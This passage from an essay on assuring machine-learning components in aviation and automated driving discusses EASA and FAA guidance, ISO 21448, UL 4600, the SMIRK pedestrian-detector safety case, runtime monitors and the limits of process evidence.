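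These specifications are general, and EASA still has to connect them to the rules for particular kinds of aircraft and operation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, lists the regulations involved, including those on airworthiness and drones. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. A summary EASA (2026) prepared for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities lists the first proposal among its recent work but not a second.

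EASA has extended its concept paper, which tells applicants what the agency is likely to expect but isn't law. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Its examples include a camera-based landing guidance system and an automatic taxiing system. Proposed Issue 03 came out on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present.

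According to the blog summary, one idea in the new paper is a "net safety benefit". An AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, within limits and never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good argument for this, because if a camera spots aircraft that pilots overlook, keeping it out of cockpits also leads to deaths. But a lower level requires less evidence, and the applicant needs good evidence to establish the benefit. If a detector also distracts pilots with aircraft that aren't there, somebody has to measure how often it does so, and how often it spots aircraft that pilots miss, to determine whether it helps or harms.

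Both authorities would prefer a shared standard like DO-178C. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, which is writing one under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. According to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and only up to level C. There is no agreement yet on levels A and B. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

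The slides also define a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. Elsewhere they equate safety in machine learning with performance at a threshold and an accepted amount of error. Together, these definitions imply that a model is "correct" if its error rate stays below a limit. An aircraft detector could therefore be correct and still miss white gliders every time, if white gliders are rare enough.

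The FAA objects to the draft because it concentrates on how developers work and says too little about the network they end up with. It has described six properties that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- what the network does inside its operational domain, and what it does outside
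- the error to expect in later use
- the statistical confidence in the outputs
- how much a change to the input alters the output
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs

The objection is sound, because passengers depend on the network in the aircraft, however good its paperwork. The list suits a network like the one that recommends altitudes, since an engineer can write down the valid range of each input and check that the data cover it. For a camera, every combination of pixel values is a possible input, but nearly all of them are meaningless noise, and nobody can list the ones that show a runway. The FAA asks for the property, but that hasn't solved the problem. So far, the agency has decided what evidence to accept project by project, starting with functions that matter little.

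### What the car standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers faults, but a camera blinded by low sun isn't faulty. ISO 21448, published in 2022, was written to cover such cases. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means avoiding harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation.

Engineers using ISO 21448 classify driving situations by whether they are known or unknown and whether the system is safe or dangerous in them. For known dangers, they look for triggering conditions, such as a pedestrian with the sun behind her. They then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for unknown dangers through long test drives, simulation and analysis, and argue that few remain.

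Code review never supplied what the standard requires here, because a program can match its requirements perfectly even when those requirements are wrong. The standard's weak point is the search for unknown problems. Casper and colleagues hid faults in an ImageNet classifier, and people often failed to find them even when given a short list of possible answers.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to AI components. It calls for safety requirements for the component, controlled handling of data sets from collection to maintenance, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard.

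UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, centers on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics the argument must address and calls for independent assessment. But it prescribes no particular test and sets no pass mark, so two manufacturers could accept very different risks and both conform.

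The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, has been preparing rules on automated driving along similar lines and scheduled a vote for June 2026. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, vehicle tests and in-service reports.

### The safety case for SMIRK

SMIRK's developers published a complete safety case for its pedestrian detector. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that divides the safety argument for a learned component into six stages. Each stage ends in claims that an assessor can challenge.

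| AMLAS stage | What it contains for SMIRK |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | The two hazards, the simulated rural road and the detector's place in the system |
| Safety requirements | Limits on missed pedestrians, false detections and errors in position |
| Data | Simulated images with automatic labels, and some human figures held back |
| Learning | The choice of network, the training settings and the results during development |
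| Verification | Tests by engineers who had no part in the training |
| Deployment | The detector running inside SMIRK, with its check for unfamiliar images |

At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds. The radar therefore triggers the detector at roughly that distance, and the accuracy requirement covers pedestrians within 80 metres. If the car can brake at 7 m/s², it needs about 27 metres to stop. That leaves about 51 metres, or 26 frames, for the detector to find a person standing in the road in time to stop.

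If misses were independent, a miss rate of 7% per frame would make the chance of missing a pedestrian in all 26 frames about 10⁻³⁰. But misses cluster, so the requirement on runs of five frames matters far more than the per-frame rate. It allows more than one missed frame in up to 1% of runs. A detector could therefore pass even if it missed one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame, as long as it detected everyone else.

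Another requirement allows false detections in no more than 0.1% of images. At ten frames a second, a detector that ran all the time could report a false pedestrian every 100 seconds and still meet this requirement, which would be intolerable in a car that brakes by itself. The limit is tolerable in SMIRK because the detector runs only after the radar has found something in the way. Another manufacturer therefore could not copy the limit into a camera-only design.

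A reader can find both of these points without knowing any of the detector's parameters, so a safety case restores part of what code review provided. People wrote it, and others can read it and say exactly which step they reject. An assessor who thinks one pedestrian in a hundred is too many can tell the developers to tighten the five-frame requirement.

The strength of the safety argument depends on how well its requirements match people and roads in the real world, and SMIRK was never meant to establish this. All of SMIRK's evidence comes from a simulator, so a car maker could reuse the argument's structure but would have to replace nearly all the evidence.

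### Asking less of the classifier

Engineers can also design the system so that a wrong label does less damage. One method is a runtime monitor, which checks the classifier while the vehicle is moving and rejects inputs or outputs that look wrong. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check that the input fits the conditions assumed in development, because any guarantee about performance on new images holds only under those conditions. SMIRK's second network does this by checking for unfamiliar images.

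Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector is wrong on 300 of these and on 495 of the other 99,000. A monitor rejects 90% of the unfamiliar images and mistakenly rejects 2% of the familiar ones, whether or not the detector was right about them.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on unfamiliar images | 300 | 30 |
| Errors on familiar images | 495 | about 485 |
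| Images rejected | 0 | 2,880 |

The monitor removes most of the errors it was built to catch but few of the others. It also rejects 1,980 familiar images. In SMIRK, the car doesn't brake when the monitor rejects an image, so some of those rejections would be new misses, with only the driver left as protection. A monitor is much more useful when the vehicle can do something safe after a rejection. A taxiing aircraft can stop and let the pilot take over, which a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't do as easily.

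SMIRK's monitor is itself a trained network, so it is as hard to review as the detector. Simple hand-written checks avoid this problem. For example, SMIRK's rule for rejecting pedestrians detected in mid-air takes a few lines of code that anyone can read. But such checks mostly catch false detections, because they examine the position and size of the box the detector reports for each person. An overlooked person has no box, so a check would have to find that person in the image, which would require a better pedestrian detector than the one being checked.

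NASA (2023) recommended in a set of slides that aviation begin with simple functions that are not safety-critical, then move on to functions with clear requirements, a way to check the answer, and a way to intervene and limit the harm if the answer is wrong. An altitude recommendation has all three, and so does a camera's estimate of an aircraft's position on a taxiway, as long as satellite navigation can confirm it. Detecting a pedestrian with one camera has no clear requirements, and the only safeguard against a wrong answer is a driver who may not be looking.

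A different sensor can supply the missing check, since a radar return with no matching box suggests that the detector failed to detect an object. Salay and Czarnecki's programmed obstacle detector is a safety net, a simpler system that takes over when the learned one is about to cause harm. The net can replace the classifier as the part responsible for safety only if it detects danger without the classifier's help, and early enough to act. It must also have a safe action available and rarely intervene without need, because engineers may otherwise switch it off, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency braking. Reviewers can read the net's code, but whether it meets these conditions depends on its sensors and the road.

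In ordinary aircraft design, a reliable backup sometimes allows a lower integrity level for the part it protects. EASA does not allow this merely because a network is one part of a larger system. The network must still meet its assigned level in full, so for now developers cannot avoid the limit on levels A and B just by placing a network inside a larger system. This caution is reasonable because separately built components often fail on the same inputs.

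Proposed Issue 03 discusses the idea for aircraft without a pilot. The blog summary describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors in place of a person. EASA would then have to decide what evidence would show that this system recognises danger as well as a person would.

### One network from camera to steering wheel

All of these designs need the classifier to produce an intermediate output, such as a box around a pedestrian. SMIRK's developers state a miss rate for that output, a monitor examines the output, and a perception contract limits its error. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, so it has no such intermediate output.

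Testers can't check whether an end-to-end car meets the requirement to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, because its network never has to report a pedestrian and so they can't count the misses. If the car fails to slow for someone at the kerb, it may have missed her, or it may have detected her and predicted that she was unlikely to step out. Testers can observe only that the car did not slow down, and in many cases an attentive driver wouldn't have slowed either.

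The draft aviation standard would have the same problem. It separates the learned part, which it calls a machine learning constituent, from the rest of the system and applies conventional methods to the rest. In an end-to-end system, the learned part handles nearly the whole driving task. Its requirement is then the requirement for the vehicle, roughly "drive safely", so separating it out doesn't make the engineers' problem any easier.

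Developers can train the network to produce extra outputs, such as boxes around people, for engineers to inspect. But the steering need not depend on those boxes. The network could correctly draw a box around a cyclist and still steer into her, or avoid her without drawing one. To use the boxes as evidence, engineers would have to show that the steering depends on them, which requires an understanding of the network that they lack.

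There is still a case for end-to-end driving, because interfaces that people design can themselves be dangerous. In Tempe, the software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label, because its designers had made tracking depend on labels. A single network need not rely on such labels, and it can use cues that no designer thought of passing on, such as the way someone glances at the traffic before crossing. It may well drive better, but an assessor would have to judge that from the behaviour of whole vehicles, over the enormous distances needed to measure how often rare crashes occur, and could not build up confidence by checking the parts.

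### Good process and low failure rates

Most of this evidence shows that people worked carefully. A developer could label every image twice, restrict access to the test set, document each training run and still deliver a detector that misses people in wheelchairs. Even the figures in a safety case, such as SMIRK's 7%, are only indirect evidence of the rate of fatal mistakes per hour of driving.

A safety case can be biased, because the people who write it usually want the system approved and it is easy to collect evidence for a conclusion one has already reached. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, a year after a safety case for that aircraft type was completed. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that a general belief that the Nimrod was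 safe anyway had undermined the work. The Nimrod was conventional engineering that people could inspect, whereas reviewers of a trained network have fewer independent ways to detect a mistaken assumption that it is safe.

Defenders of process evidence can reply that certification of conventional software has always depended on it. Even a level A program has no measured failure rate, so rejecting a network for lacking one would be inconsistent. EASA's process also includes measuring performance on independent data, which DO-178C does not require for ordinary code.

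The reply is partly fair, but the two kinds of process have very different histories. Certified aircraft software has been in service for decades, and the process as a whole has produced safe programs many times. Learning assurance has hardly any record. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a method known only by its record gives an expected chance of only 2/3 that the next project succeeds after a single success.

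Proposed Issue 03 suggests one way to build a record, again according to the blog summary. A network can run in "shadow operations", in which it processes real data without influencing the flight and engineers collect the results. How much this helps depends on the level the network must meet. The FAA's limits for system failures, applied to the network alone, give a rough estimate. A major failure condition, which usually corresponds to level C, allows about one failure in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day each would reach in 300 days. For a hazardous condition, usually level B, the limit is a hundred times stricter, and the same fleet would need 82 years.
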